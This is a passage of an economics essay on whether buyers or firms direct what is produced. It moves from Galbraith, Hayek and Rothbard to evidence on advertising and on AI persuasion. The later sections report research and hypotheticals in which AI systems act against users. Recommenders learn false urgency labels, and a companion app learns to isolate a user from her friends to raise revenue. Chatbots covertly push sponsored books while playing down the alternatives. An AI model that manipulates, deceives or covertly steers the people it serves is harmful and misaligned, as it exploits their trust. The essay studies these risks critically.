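Galbraith took up this question in *The New Industrial State* (1967). His son, the economist James K. Galbraith, summarises the book in *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*, published in The Nation. In what the elder Galbraith called the accepted sequence, consumers' preferences come first. Firms offer products, sell what they can, discount the rest and try to do better next time. In his revised sequence, a large firm starts from the designs and technology it has, decides what it would like to make, and then uses its advertising and consumer-credit staff to get people to buy it.

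Galbraith thought modern technology left firms little choice but to manage demand for their own products, which he called specific demand. An aircraft or a new car takes many engineers years to develop, and a company that has committed so much money cannot wait to see whether anyone wants the result. James Galbraith describes firms' success in managing this demand as "considerable though imperfect".

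The revised sequence is more relevant than the dependence effect to whether a firm's power counts as human influence, because it concerns power rather than the value of production. Shoppers can steer the grocer whether or not the town urgently needs spiced bread. But if the grocer chose the bread and then got the town to want it, the sales are evidence of the grocer's influence over the shoppers.

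Responsiveness cannot reveal which sequence a firm follows. If 100 more people ask for spiced bread, the grocer bakes 100 more loaves either way. The difference would appear only if shoppers, left alone, had preferred something else. Under the accepted sequence the grocer would bake that instead, and under the revised sequence it would put up more posters. Counterfactual control therefore needs a further amendment, so that buyers' wants count only to the extent that the seller did not steer them. The own-demand share, a, is an illustrative measure of that extent:

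a = (purchases buyers would have made without the seller's steering) / (all purchases)

Galbraith thought that power in a large corporation belonged to the "technostructure", the managers and specialists whose committees make the decisions. An unstaffed firm has no such people, but it could still follow the revised sequence, because software can choose a product and then design a campaign for it.

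Critics replied that large firms often fail to sell what they plan. In the introduction to a later edition of *The Affluent Society* (1998), Galbraith recalled that textbook writers cited the failure of Ford's Edsel against him. David Henderson's biography of Galbraith for Econlib uses General Motors instead. Galbraith had written in 1967 that General Motors' designs "do not reflect the current mode, but are the current mode". The company sold about half the cars in the United States at the time, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half. James Galbraith answers that many of the lost sales went to Japanese firms that belonged to a planning system of their own, so one planner had taken sales from another.

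These accounts are compatible. General Motors could not make buyers want its cars once they could get others, so rivals do limit any one firm's control over demand, though in this case it took decades. But the buyers who left were still choosing among cars that large companies had planned years before.

### What Hayek's reply leaves open

The best-known reply to the dependence effect is Friedrich Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). Hayek, like Ludwig von Mises an Austrian School economist, accepted that producers and other people give us most of our wants. He wrote that probably only the desires for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that we learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. He argued that if a want had to be original to matter, literature would be worthless, because nobody wanted novels before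 somebody wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him.

This defeats step 2 of Galbraith's argument. Defenders of consumer sovereignty can also accept it without giving up their position. Fellner and Spash (2014) report in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* that even William Hutt held that people acquire their tastes and act largely from habit.

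Hayek also complained that phrases such as "production creates the wants" suggest, without quite stating, that producers have the power to determine what people want. He argued that every producer tries to do this, but how far each succeeds depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences. Producers' uncoordinated efforts are one part of the surroundings in which people develop tastes, and each consumer still chooses among competing offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what its customers want.

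This answer works well for a baker in a town with other bakers, because its posters for spiced bread compete with theirs and with whatever people grew up eating. It is less convincing about wants that every seller encourages. Bakers promote different breads, but none pays for posters advising people to eat less bread, so together they can push people toward eating bread without coordinating. This combined effect is a problem for the claim that consumers direct the economy as a whole, but it gives no single baker power over its customers.

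Hayek also considered, in one sentence, a consumer under pressure from only one producer. He thought that the "much more powerful example of his fellows" would soon offset any harm. But other people's example can do this only if the consumer sees what they choose and the same producer has not shaped their choices too. Shoppers can see what bread others buy, but a user of the companion app talks to its character in private, and if her friends use the same app, their example may strengthen its influence. Hayek's reply therefore does not cover the case his concession was about, a seller that can shape one buyer's choice on its own. Experiments with AI persuasion are a better guide to how strong that influence can be.

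In *Consumer sovereignty in the digital society* (2022), Alexandre Chirat, a historian of economic thought, argues that the internet has made Galbraith's case stronger. He argues that online behavioural advertising, in which a platform uses data about what each person does online to decide which advertisements to show them, strengthens both the dependence effect and the revised sequence. He also describes platform capitalism as a mature form of Galbraith's industrial state, in which digital platforms have largely taken over from manufacturers in directing where resources go.

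Chirat's claim about the strength of this advertising needs evidence from actual purchases, but platforms complicate Hayek's account either way. A hundred sellers may compete for a shopper's attention while one company decides which of them she hears from. An assessor who counted only the sellers would conclude that she was under many independent influences, and would miss the single ranking system that selects among them.

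### Whether advertising can create a want at all

Murray Rothbard rejected Galbraith's claim. In a part of his treatise that the Mises Institute publishes as *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, he argued that advertising can persuade people but cannot create their wants, because each person must adopt for himself the ideas on which he acts. He added that Galbraith himself had apparently easily resisted the advertisements that were supposed to determine what everyone else bought.

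A seller can influence what people buy without determining every choice, so the joke is fair only against those who think advertising has that much power. If posters persuade 7 shoppers in 100 to buy bread they would not otherwise have bought, the grocer has changed what the town buys, even though all seven made up their own minds and the other 93 paid no attention.

Rothbard's argument from cost is better. He asked why a firm would go to the trouble of making people want a blue cleanser if they already want one that needs no rubbing. Serving an existing want is normally cheaper than inventing a new one, and companies pay for market research because they need to learn what people want. Customers can also check the seller's claims, and they will not buy a "no-rub" cleanser again if they still have to rub.

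This is less reassuring when changing what people want costs less than making what they already want. Suppose the grocer could refit its ovens for $50,000 to bake the bread people already want, or spend $5,000 persuading them to like the bread it can bake now. A system that maximised profit would choose persuasion. Market research would help with either plan, and James Galbraith includes it among the steps of the revised sequence. The customer's check also has limits. Anyone can see whether a cleanser has worked on the kitchen floor, but a person who has come to rely on a companion app may be unable to judge well how it has affected her.

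The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took a more radical view. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from one person to another. On their theory, people want goods only for what they can produce by combining them with time and skill, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it. If the same enjoyment now takes her two hours of listening instead of four, she can be expected to enjoy more music as a result, though her taste for it has not changed.

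Each use of heroin, by contrast, makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as its cost rises, he takes more heroin over time and gets less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody can prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. In later work, which Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* introduces, Becker and Kevin Murphy treated advertisements as complements to the products they promote. A complement makes another good worth more to the buyer, as butter does for bread.

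Sellers can change what people buy even if tastes never change, an assumption that rules out Galbraith's charge that sellers create tastes. On Stigler and Becker's theory, a dealer who gives away the first few doses of a drug changes what the user will buy for years without changing the user's tastes. It is therefore more useful for an assessor to ask how a seller changed people's purchases than whether economists would call the result a new taste.

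In the early 1970s, the radical American economist Herbert Gintis rejected the assumption that preferences are given, but he also thought that Galbraith put too much weight on manipulation by advertisers. He thought that preferences develop within the institutions where people live and work. People may have good reason to want more goods if their society offers few other satisfactions, such as rewarding work or a close community. For example, a lonely person may want a companion app much more because she has no other company, even if the app's marketing had no effect on her. Banning advertisements would do little about such wants. They are the buyer's own in the sense that the seller did not steer her toward them, but they are poor evidence that she would choose the same thing if she had better options.

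### What television advertising does to sales

The best evidence on conventional advertising suggests that it changes purchases much less than Galbraith or most advertisers supposed. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affected American sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods.

The main difficulty was that firms advertise where and when they already expect to sell. Ice cream makers, for example, advertise in summer, when people would eat more ice cream anyway. The researchers got around this by using how television stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and have to buy the rest from whatever slots remain. The exact week an advertisement runs in a given city is therefore partly accidental. The researchers compared each store's sales in weeks with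 more advertising than expected for the season and month to its sales in weeks with less. They assumed that an advertisement keeps 90% of its effect from one week to the next, so about 35% remains after ten weeks. As a check, they compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets and got nearly the same distribution of results.

For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014%, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. The mean effect was 0.023%, and two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier estimates were higher, averaging 0.05% for established products in 1980s experiments that showed different advertisements to randomly chosen households, and more than 0.15% in reviews of the published literature.

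Most of the brands were also losing money on their advertising. At a margin of 30% of the retail price, the median brand got back about 12 cents for each dollar spent on a typical week's advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may keep spending because they believe inflated estimates of advertising's effect, or because their careers would suffer if the campaigns turned out to be useless.

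These results also give a rough value for a. Compared with no advertising, the median brand's whole schedule returned about 43 cents of profit per dollar spent. At a margin of 30 cents on each dollar of sales, that means $1.42 of extra sales. If such a brand spends 5% of its sales revenue on television advertising, the advertising accounts for 5% × 1.42, or about 7%, of its sales, and a is about 0.93.

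At least for this kind of product, a company that must double its television advertising to sell 1% more is not managing demand nearly as successfully as Galbraith described in his revised sequence. Hayek's view that no producer determines what people want fits the figures much better.

The figures are weaker evidence about where the wants came from. These were large, established brands, and many of their buyers may have formed the habit long ago, perhaps because of an early campaign. The study estimates sales without advertising by extrapolating from its present effects, so it cannot establish what sales would be if nobody had ever promoted the brand. Galbraith was especially interested in new products, which he said a firm must introduce with a campaign to arouse interest. He also made a claim about wants in general, including those that people pick up from their neighbours. Sales of a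 single brand cannot be used to determine whether all food advertising together makes people want more food, and economists who have compared total advertising with total consumption disagree about which drives the other.

Brands varied around the median. At the 30% margin, about 12% had advertising schedules that clearly paid for themselves. A television advertisement also makes the same pitch to every viewer in a market. Shapiro and colleagues expect that aiming advertisements at individuals could raise the returns, although they cite earlier studies that found online advertising ineffective. An assessor should therefore not apply 0.93 to the companion app, whose character can adapt what it says to each user.

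### Three tests of whether a want is the buyer's own

Rothbard complained that Galbraith gave no standard for deciding which wants are "created" and which are legitimate. He was right, and an assessor needs such a standard to calculate *a*. The dispute suggests three tests.

Galbraith's concern with where wants come from leads to a test of whether the want would have arisen without the seller. Hayek's point about novels is a good reason not to take this test literally. Every new product would fail it, since nobody could have wanted the grocer's spiced loaf before the grocer baked it. The assessor should leave the product and the plain facts about it in place, remove everything else the seller did, and ask whether the shopper would still have bought the loaf if it had stood on the shelf with only its price and ingredients. A chain of shops could find out by putting up posters in some towns,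 chosen at random, and not in others. If shops with posters sell 1,000 loaves each and similar shops without them sell 930, a is 0.93.

Rothbard claims that people adopt for themselves the ideas on which they act. If they do, they should be able to stand by a want after learning how the seller produced it. An assessor can run a disclosure test by telling a sample of buyers how the seller produced the want and counting how many keep buying. The test proves little for an addictive product, because people may keep buying it while wishing they could stop.

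The remaining test, drawn from Hayek's reply, is whether rival influences were available. The assessor looks for other sellers, friends or reviewers who could have changed the buyer's mind before she bought, and checks that they were independent of the seller and of each other.

The tests can disagree about the same product, such as a grocer's spiced bread. Priya ignored it for a month until the posters made her curious, and now she eats it every day. She doesn't mind when she learns that the grocer's system chose it because it was cheap to bake. Tom bought it because a poster implied that good hosts serve it. He stops buying it when he hears that the system tried forty slogans and kept the one that made people most anxious about their guests. Priya and Tom both see other bakers' advertisements. Ruth grew up on spiced bread and would buy it without any poster, but she cannot leave home and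 hears about food only through the grocer's app.

| | Would have arisen without steering | Survives disclosure | Rival influences available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | No | No | Yes |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No |

Tom could have listened to other bakers and didn't, so the presence of rivals does not guarantee that a want is the buyer's own. Ruth's case shows that a want can still be the buyer's own when the seller has no rivals, although she is unprotected because nobody would contradict the grocer if it began to steer her. The rival-influence test therefore measures how exposed a buyer is, and an assessor should report it separately instead of building it into a.

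Priya is the hard case. Galbraith would say that the grocer gave her the want, and Hayek could answer that a teacher may have given her a love of poetry in the same way. Her approval gives her some control because, knowing what she knows, she could stop buying the bread, and the grocer would have to bake something else. But her approval does not mean that she caused the grocer to bake spiced bread. The strict origin test is therefore the right basis for a, and purchases like hers can set an upper limit. If 930 of every 1,000 loaves would have sold without posters, and 40 of the other 70 went to people like Priya, a is 93% with an upper limit of 97%. Neither figure counts the last 30 loaves, bought by people like Tom, as the buyers' influence.

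The origin test would be unusually easy to run on an unstaffed firm, since its software could withhold posters or messages at random and record what happened. The disclosure test would need more care. If the grocer's system wrote the explanation of how it had promoted the bread, that explanation might itself increase sales, so the assessor would have to inspect the system's records and write the explanation herself.

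## How recommendation systems and AI persuasion change what people buy

The grocer's posters in these examples stay the same once they are up. A recommendation system can change what it shows each shopper after every visit, and a chatbot can also answer her objections. Either could therefore influence purchases more strongly than a poster does.

### Ranking and training

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks what a person sees, usually to raise clicks, time spent or sales. Suppose the unstaffed grocer's app offers forty kinds of bread and shows four on the first screen. If most shoppers never scroll further, the ranking largely determines which breads they compare.

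In a 2018 study, the economist Raluca Ursu measured how a hotel's position in search results affects what people choose. She used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. People clicked more often on hotels near the top, but once they had opened a hotel's page, its position made no difference to whether they booked. Position affected which hotels people considered but not how they judged them, so people kept some control over what they bought.

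Ranking also makes the own-demand share harder to define. A grocer can take down its posters to see what people buy without them, but a list always has some order. An assessor therefore has to choose a baseline order, such as a random one or one based on the shopper's own criteria, and each may give a different value of *a*.

Engineers usually train these systems on records of what people did, and the training reinforces whatever raises a target such as clicks or sales. Suppose the grocer's app tests two labels on its rye bread. Of every 1,000 shoppers shown each label, 50 buy a loaf when it truthfully says "baked this morning" and 60 when it falsely says "almost sold out". Training on sales will favour the false label even if nobody intended to deceive shoppers, because a sale is recorded the same way whether the shopper wanted rye or just worried that it would run out.

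Training a recommendation system on time spent has a similar fault, because people often use apps for longer than they would like. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied this in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, published in 2022. When they let people set limits on their own future use of social media and similar apps, use fell by about 16%. People who were paid to use the apps less continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

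People also stay up too late reading novels, so the 31% figure does not measure steering. But the companion app sells its users' attention, so it earns as much from an hour a user regrets as from one she enjoys. Training the app to increase time spent would reinforce both kinds of use equally.

### When a system gains by changing preferences

Over repeated contact, a system can also raise its score by changing what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this possibility mathematically. In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes them, so the first scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories gives these totals:

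- after one step, −100
- after two steps, −100 + 100 = 0
- after three steps, −100 + 100 + 100 = +100

Training for the highest total over three or more steps therefore favours converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

The companion app could face similar incentives. Suppose advertisers pay it 20 cents a week for access to a user called Lena. If the app's character starts hinting that her friends don't understand her, she gets annoyed and talks to it less, so the app earns only 5 cents a week for two weeks. After that, she sees her friends less and relies on the app more, and it earns 40 cents a week. The hints reduce the app's income over the first two weeks from 40 cents to 10, but raise it over a year from $10.40 to $20.10. The software could learn to do this without anyone at the company planning it, if the training rewarded yearly income and the software tried enough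 variations.

Scoring the system over shorter periods would remove this incentive but could create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at once but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait even when one that optimizes further ahead might not. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight possible training targets and found that each either encouraged influence people might not want or made the system too cautious to be very useful.

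Carroll and colleagues also describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a woman called Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudge when tired but welcomes it when energetic. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of the trainer and not of the recommender. So we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate. For the own-demand share, we only need to know what caused the change. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which is close to the origin test for a purchase.

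Their examples are theoretical, and experiments on real recommenders have given mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with time-ordered ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a time-ordered feed to a ranked one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but the opposite switch had no comparable effect.

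Neither experiment concerned shopping, but the difference between the two directions on X suggests a problem for origin tests. If a system has already changed what people want, switching it off may have no visible effect, so the comparison group has to include people who have never used it.

### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot can redirect people's choices. They recruited 2,012 Americans who often read ebooks and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b).

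The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these books were no better or worse on average than the others. A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The researchers then used five methods to promote the sponsored books and assigned each participant to one method.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
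|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

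Putting sponsored books first on the search page had almost no effect, and 22.4% is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Whether people searched or chatted also made little difference, as long as the chatbot described the books neutrally. The instruction to persuade made the difference, and it worked about equally well with all five models. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but that drop could also be due to chance.

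The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced choices of sponsored books by about a third and roughly halved the detection score.

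The models praised nearly every sponsored book and also played down the alternatives. Conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored choice when the model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The models chose these techniques during the conversations, so this doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices. It does suggest one reason labels helped so little, which is that they identify the sponsored books but don't show that the chatbot is underselling the rest.

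### Redirected choices and the own-demand share

The experiment supports two readings. The first is that the chatbot took control of the choice. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so their selection, not the readers' tastes, explains why people chose those books so much more often.

On the other interpretation, participants adopted the choices as their own. After picking a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five groups. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction and that most of it remained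 after the disclosure.

That conclusion is too generous to the chatbots. Readers were choosing between the book and a dollar, not between the book and the one they would otherwise have chosen, so someone could keep a thriller she quite liked without preferring it to the history she never saw. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so few had a strong attachment that the debriefing could weaken. The results also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't. Still, if readers had felt badly cheated, far more of them would probably have given up the book.

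The two rates of sponsored choice give an estimate of a for sponsored books:

a = 22.4 / 61.2 = 0.37

Of every 100 sponsored books that people chose after talking to the persuasive chatbot, about 37 match what they would have chosen from the search page, and persuasion accounts for the other 63. Sampling error alone could put the true number of matches anywhere from about 28 to 47.

The calculation assumes that the search page shows what readers would have done without steering. If the baseline is pure chance instead, a is 0.33, and if it is the neutral chatbot, a is 0.44. The calculation also assumes that persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have picked. It counts any sponsored book as a match, although a reader might have picked one sponsored book from the search page and a different one after the chat. If many readers did this, the true figure is lower.

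The estimate applies only to sponsored books. The chatbot redirected 38.8% of all choices, so *a* for everything people chose through it is 0.61. For sponsored books, *a* is 0.40 with labels and 0.55 with covert persuasion. Counting the redirected choices that readers would stand by after disclosure gives an upper limit of about 0.9, if that share is six in seven, as the debriefing results loosely suggest. The gap between 0.37 and 0.9 comes mostly from the difference between the two readings, and a larger sample would not remove it.

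An assessor should be careful about applying these numbers to a real firm. The participants weren't spending their own money, and each chose one cheap product in a single sitting. People buying a car would check more. But a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, which could make persuasion stronger.

### Donations, brand searches and everyday chats

Talking to an AI can also change how much people give to charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI model and 18 professional canvassers asked people by text to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the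 AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group.

About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A short exchange can evidently redirect a payment without creating a lasting preference. Bob's conversion is different because it depends on repeated contact.

In related experiments on political attitudes, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could produce. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell who was making things up. This weakens Murray Rothbard's reassurance that customers can check what sellers tell them, at least for claims that buyers cannot test for themselves.

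Evidence from ordinary use is less rigorous. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked consenting users' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at assistants' recommendations of brands that the person hadn't recently looked at online. People searched for the brand in the week after 7.2% of these recommendations, compared with 2.9% in matched earlier weeks. Visits to the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to its pages at retailers from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for similar brands that the assistant had not named barely rose.

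A second study, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), followed shoppers to twenty large online retailers. For every 100 answers that named a specific product, 2.07 led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. But shoppers still considered alternatives, looking at two or more products in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits.

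Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells this measurement and benefits if brands believe that assistants' recommendations matter. They withhold their sample sizes as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check the work. They did not observe purchases or randomize the assistants' recommendations, and some people might have searched for the brand anyway. Even if the effect is real, it does not establish steering, because an assistant that names the right running watch for a shopper's needs has done what the shopper asked.

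In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that chatbots change what people value. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from a week in December 2025. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential for value distortion, in which a user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI. They detected no case in which a user's values had actually been distorted, but this is weak evidence of safety because someone whose values have shifted may not notice or mention it.

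Their other results are more worrying for the companion app. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with such potential got more approval than average, so training on these ratings could reinforce the behaviour that worried the researchers. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, so the company has published an unfavourable result about its own product, Claude.

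### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. More than 100,000 advertisers had used the service by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That announcement lists the ads as available in 89 countries, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 and reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

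OpenAI's stated rule is that advertisements must stay separate from answers. They appear on marked cards below an answer and relate to the conversation, but advertisers cannot change the answer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to this rule, its advertising is closer to a neutral chatbot showing sponsored books first than to a chatbot arguing for them, and an own-demand share of 0.37 would be wrong for products advertised this way. The business is also less powerful than its growth suggests. Digiday reports that fewer than half of eligible users in the most established markets see advertisements, and that there are doubts about how many clicks turn into sales.

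The formats are changing quickly, however. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a prompt. Businesses can also run their own AI agents inside ChatGPT and pay to promote them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*. A business can use such an agent to argue for its products in conversation. The user may well know whose agent it is, but more than half of the readers in the book experiment chose what the chatbot promoted even after receiving a warning.

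### Assistants that work for the buyer

The abilities that let software sell to people could also help people resist sellers. An assistant loyal to the buyer could compare offers, expose bad conduct and bargain, each of which would strengthen consumer sovereignty where it is weak.

Comparison makes it easier for shoppers to leave a firm. The unstaffed grocer has a Lerner index of 0.2 on bread, so a 1% price rise reduces its bread sales by 5%. If assistants checked every shop's prices, the same rise might reduce sales by 10%, and the index would fall to 0.1. A loaf that costs $1.60 to supply would then sell for about $1.78 instead of $2. Shoppers do seem to consider price when they use AI. In an August 2026 PYMNTS survey, 27.5% of people named the best price or a discount as their main reason for where they made their latest AI-assisted purchase, while 2.5% named a direct link from the AI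 tool.

An assistant could also search public records and tell its user that the grocer is leasing farmland and leaving it idle. It could then find out how many other customers object, which nobody can learn from sales figures.

Bargaining could change the most, because it would let buyers act together on preferences they can't express through individual purchases. Suppose it would cost the grocer $300 a week to stop its lorries driving past at night, and each of its 10,000 customers would pay 5 cents a week for the quiet. Their assistants could collect promises that take effect only if 6,000 people join, and make the grocer a single offer. Some customers would hold back, hoping others would pay, but the offer could succeed even if 4,000 held back. Buyers would then have counterfactual control over the lorries, which they lack when each shops alone.

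All of this depends on whether the assistant acts in the user's interest. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* describes a product that can suggest and make purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI says the assistant may weigh price, availability and reviews against the user's budget when it shops, but has not disclosed how much weight each gets. The company says it is focusing on the assistant without ads for now. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst quoted in the article, expects ads aimed at AI agents to emerge from 2027.

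Competition cannot remove an assistant's disloyalty if customers don't notice it. This weakens a reply that a defender of consumer sovereignty might make, that people will abandon a disloyal assistant just as they abandon a bad grocer. More than three quarters of the people who talked to Salvi's openly persuasive chatbot did not notice the promotion. Disclosure after the fact may do more, since some readers gave up their books when they learned about the promotion.

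The same experiment gives some grounds for optimism. Without an instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way, so current models can be even-handed if their operators allow it. But even-handedness may not be enough to help buyers. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but no more confident that they had chosen the right book.

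### Testing whether an assistant helps or steers

An assessor can first test an AI shopping assistant without any shoppers. She gives it 1,000 shopping requests, then repeats them with a different company paying to promote its products. Next, she restores the original sponsor and changes what the buyers ask for. If 400 recommendations change to favor the new sponsor and only 100 change to match the new requests, sellers influence the recommendations more than buyers do. The reverse result would show that the recommendations mainly follow buyers' wishes, but it would not show whether buyers act on them.

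Iannelli and Ai propose testing that second step by randomly choosing which of several suitable products an assistant names and measuring the visits that follow. With the retailers' order records, researchers could also measure purchases. They could check months later whether people had returned the product or bought it again, which would be a better sign of a genuine preference than keeping a book instead of a dollar.

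To learn whether assistants mainly help or mainly steer buyers across a whole market, researchers would have to compare assistants with different sources of income. They could record what several thousand people need and can afford, then randomly give each person an assistant funded by users, one funded by advertisers, or none. If assistants mainly help, people who have one should pay less for the same goods and buy more of what meets their recorded needs. If they mainly steer, purchases should shift towards firms that pay for promotion, especially among people with the advertiser-funded assistant.

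Such a trial would have to last a year or more to detect preference changes like Bob's. Researchers would also need to give some new users of the companion app, from their first day, a version whose training doesn't reward time spent or advertising income. If the two groups wanted different things at the end of the year, the app would have caused the difference.

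## Counting unequal buyers and people who are not customers

Suppose an assessor finds that the unstaffed grocer sells to households, adjusts its stock to what they buy and doesn't shape what they want. She can credit its choice of products to its buyers, but some buyers spend far more than others, and many people whose lives a firm changes never buy anything from it.

If only rich people steered a grocer, its power would still be human influence, just as an aristocracy is still government by people. Unequal spending affects which people have that influence. Leaving out non-customers can weaken the case for consumer sovereignty more. The people who care most about some of a firm's conduct may buy nothing from it, while its customers may not know about that conduct. In that case, nobody steers the conduct by buying.

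### How unequally Americans spend

The main official figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) reports that the average American household in the top fifth by income spent $159,512 in 2025, while the average household in the bottom fifth spent $37,935. The top fifth accounted for 38.9% of the spending, almost exactly as much as the bottom three fifths together.

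Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimates the top fifth's share of consumer spending at about 60%, according to *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026). The common claim that a tenth of Americans do half the buying comes from its estimate of 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, reported in Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Moody's has since allowed for taxes and now estimates the top tenth's share at 45.8% for 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The official survey puts it at only 22.9% for 2024.

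The gap comes from the methods. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) explains that Moody's estimates spending indirectly, by using wealth data to estimate how much each income group saves and subtracting this from the group's disposable income. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receive only 30% to 37% of disposable income on most estimates. They also save a larger share of it than other people do, so their share of spending should be even lower. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because rich people can also spend by selling shares or borrowing against them.

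The survey has the opposite fault. It captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it omits items such as employer-paid health care. People with the highest incomes are also the most reluctant to answer. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) puts the American top tenth's share at 33%, between the two extremes.

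Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's figures, has said he is more confident that the rich's share has risen over 30 years than he is about its level. The rise is also disputed. An experimental government series that combines the survey with the national accounts puts the top tenth's share at 26.3% in 2000 and 25.7% in 2023. Pantheon Macroeconomics, another research firm, finds that the wealthiest households' share has stayed near 40% for 25 years, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026).

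### The effective number of buyers

The claim that a tenth of people do half the buying is probably an overestimate for the United States, but it makes a simple example. Suppose a town of 100 people spends $1,000 a day. The richest ten spend $50 each, and the other ninety spend about $5.56 each. Each of the ten therefore has nine times the weight of each of the ninety.

One can summarise this inequality by the number of equal buyers whose spending would be just as concentrated. If person i makes a share sᵢ of all purchases, then

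effective number of buyers = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₀²)

With equal spending, every share is 0.01, the squares add up to 0.01, and the effective number is 100. In the unequal town, ten people have shares of 0.05 and ninety have shares of about 0.00556, so

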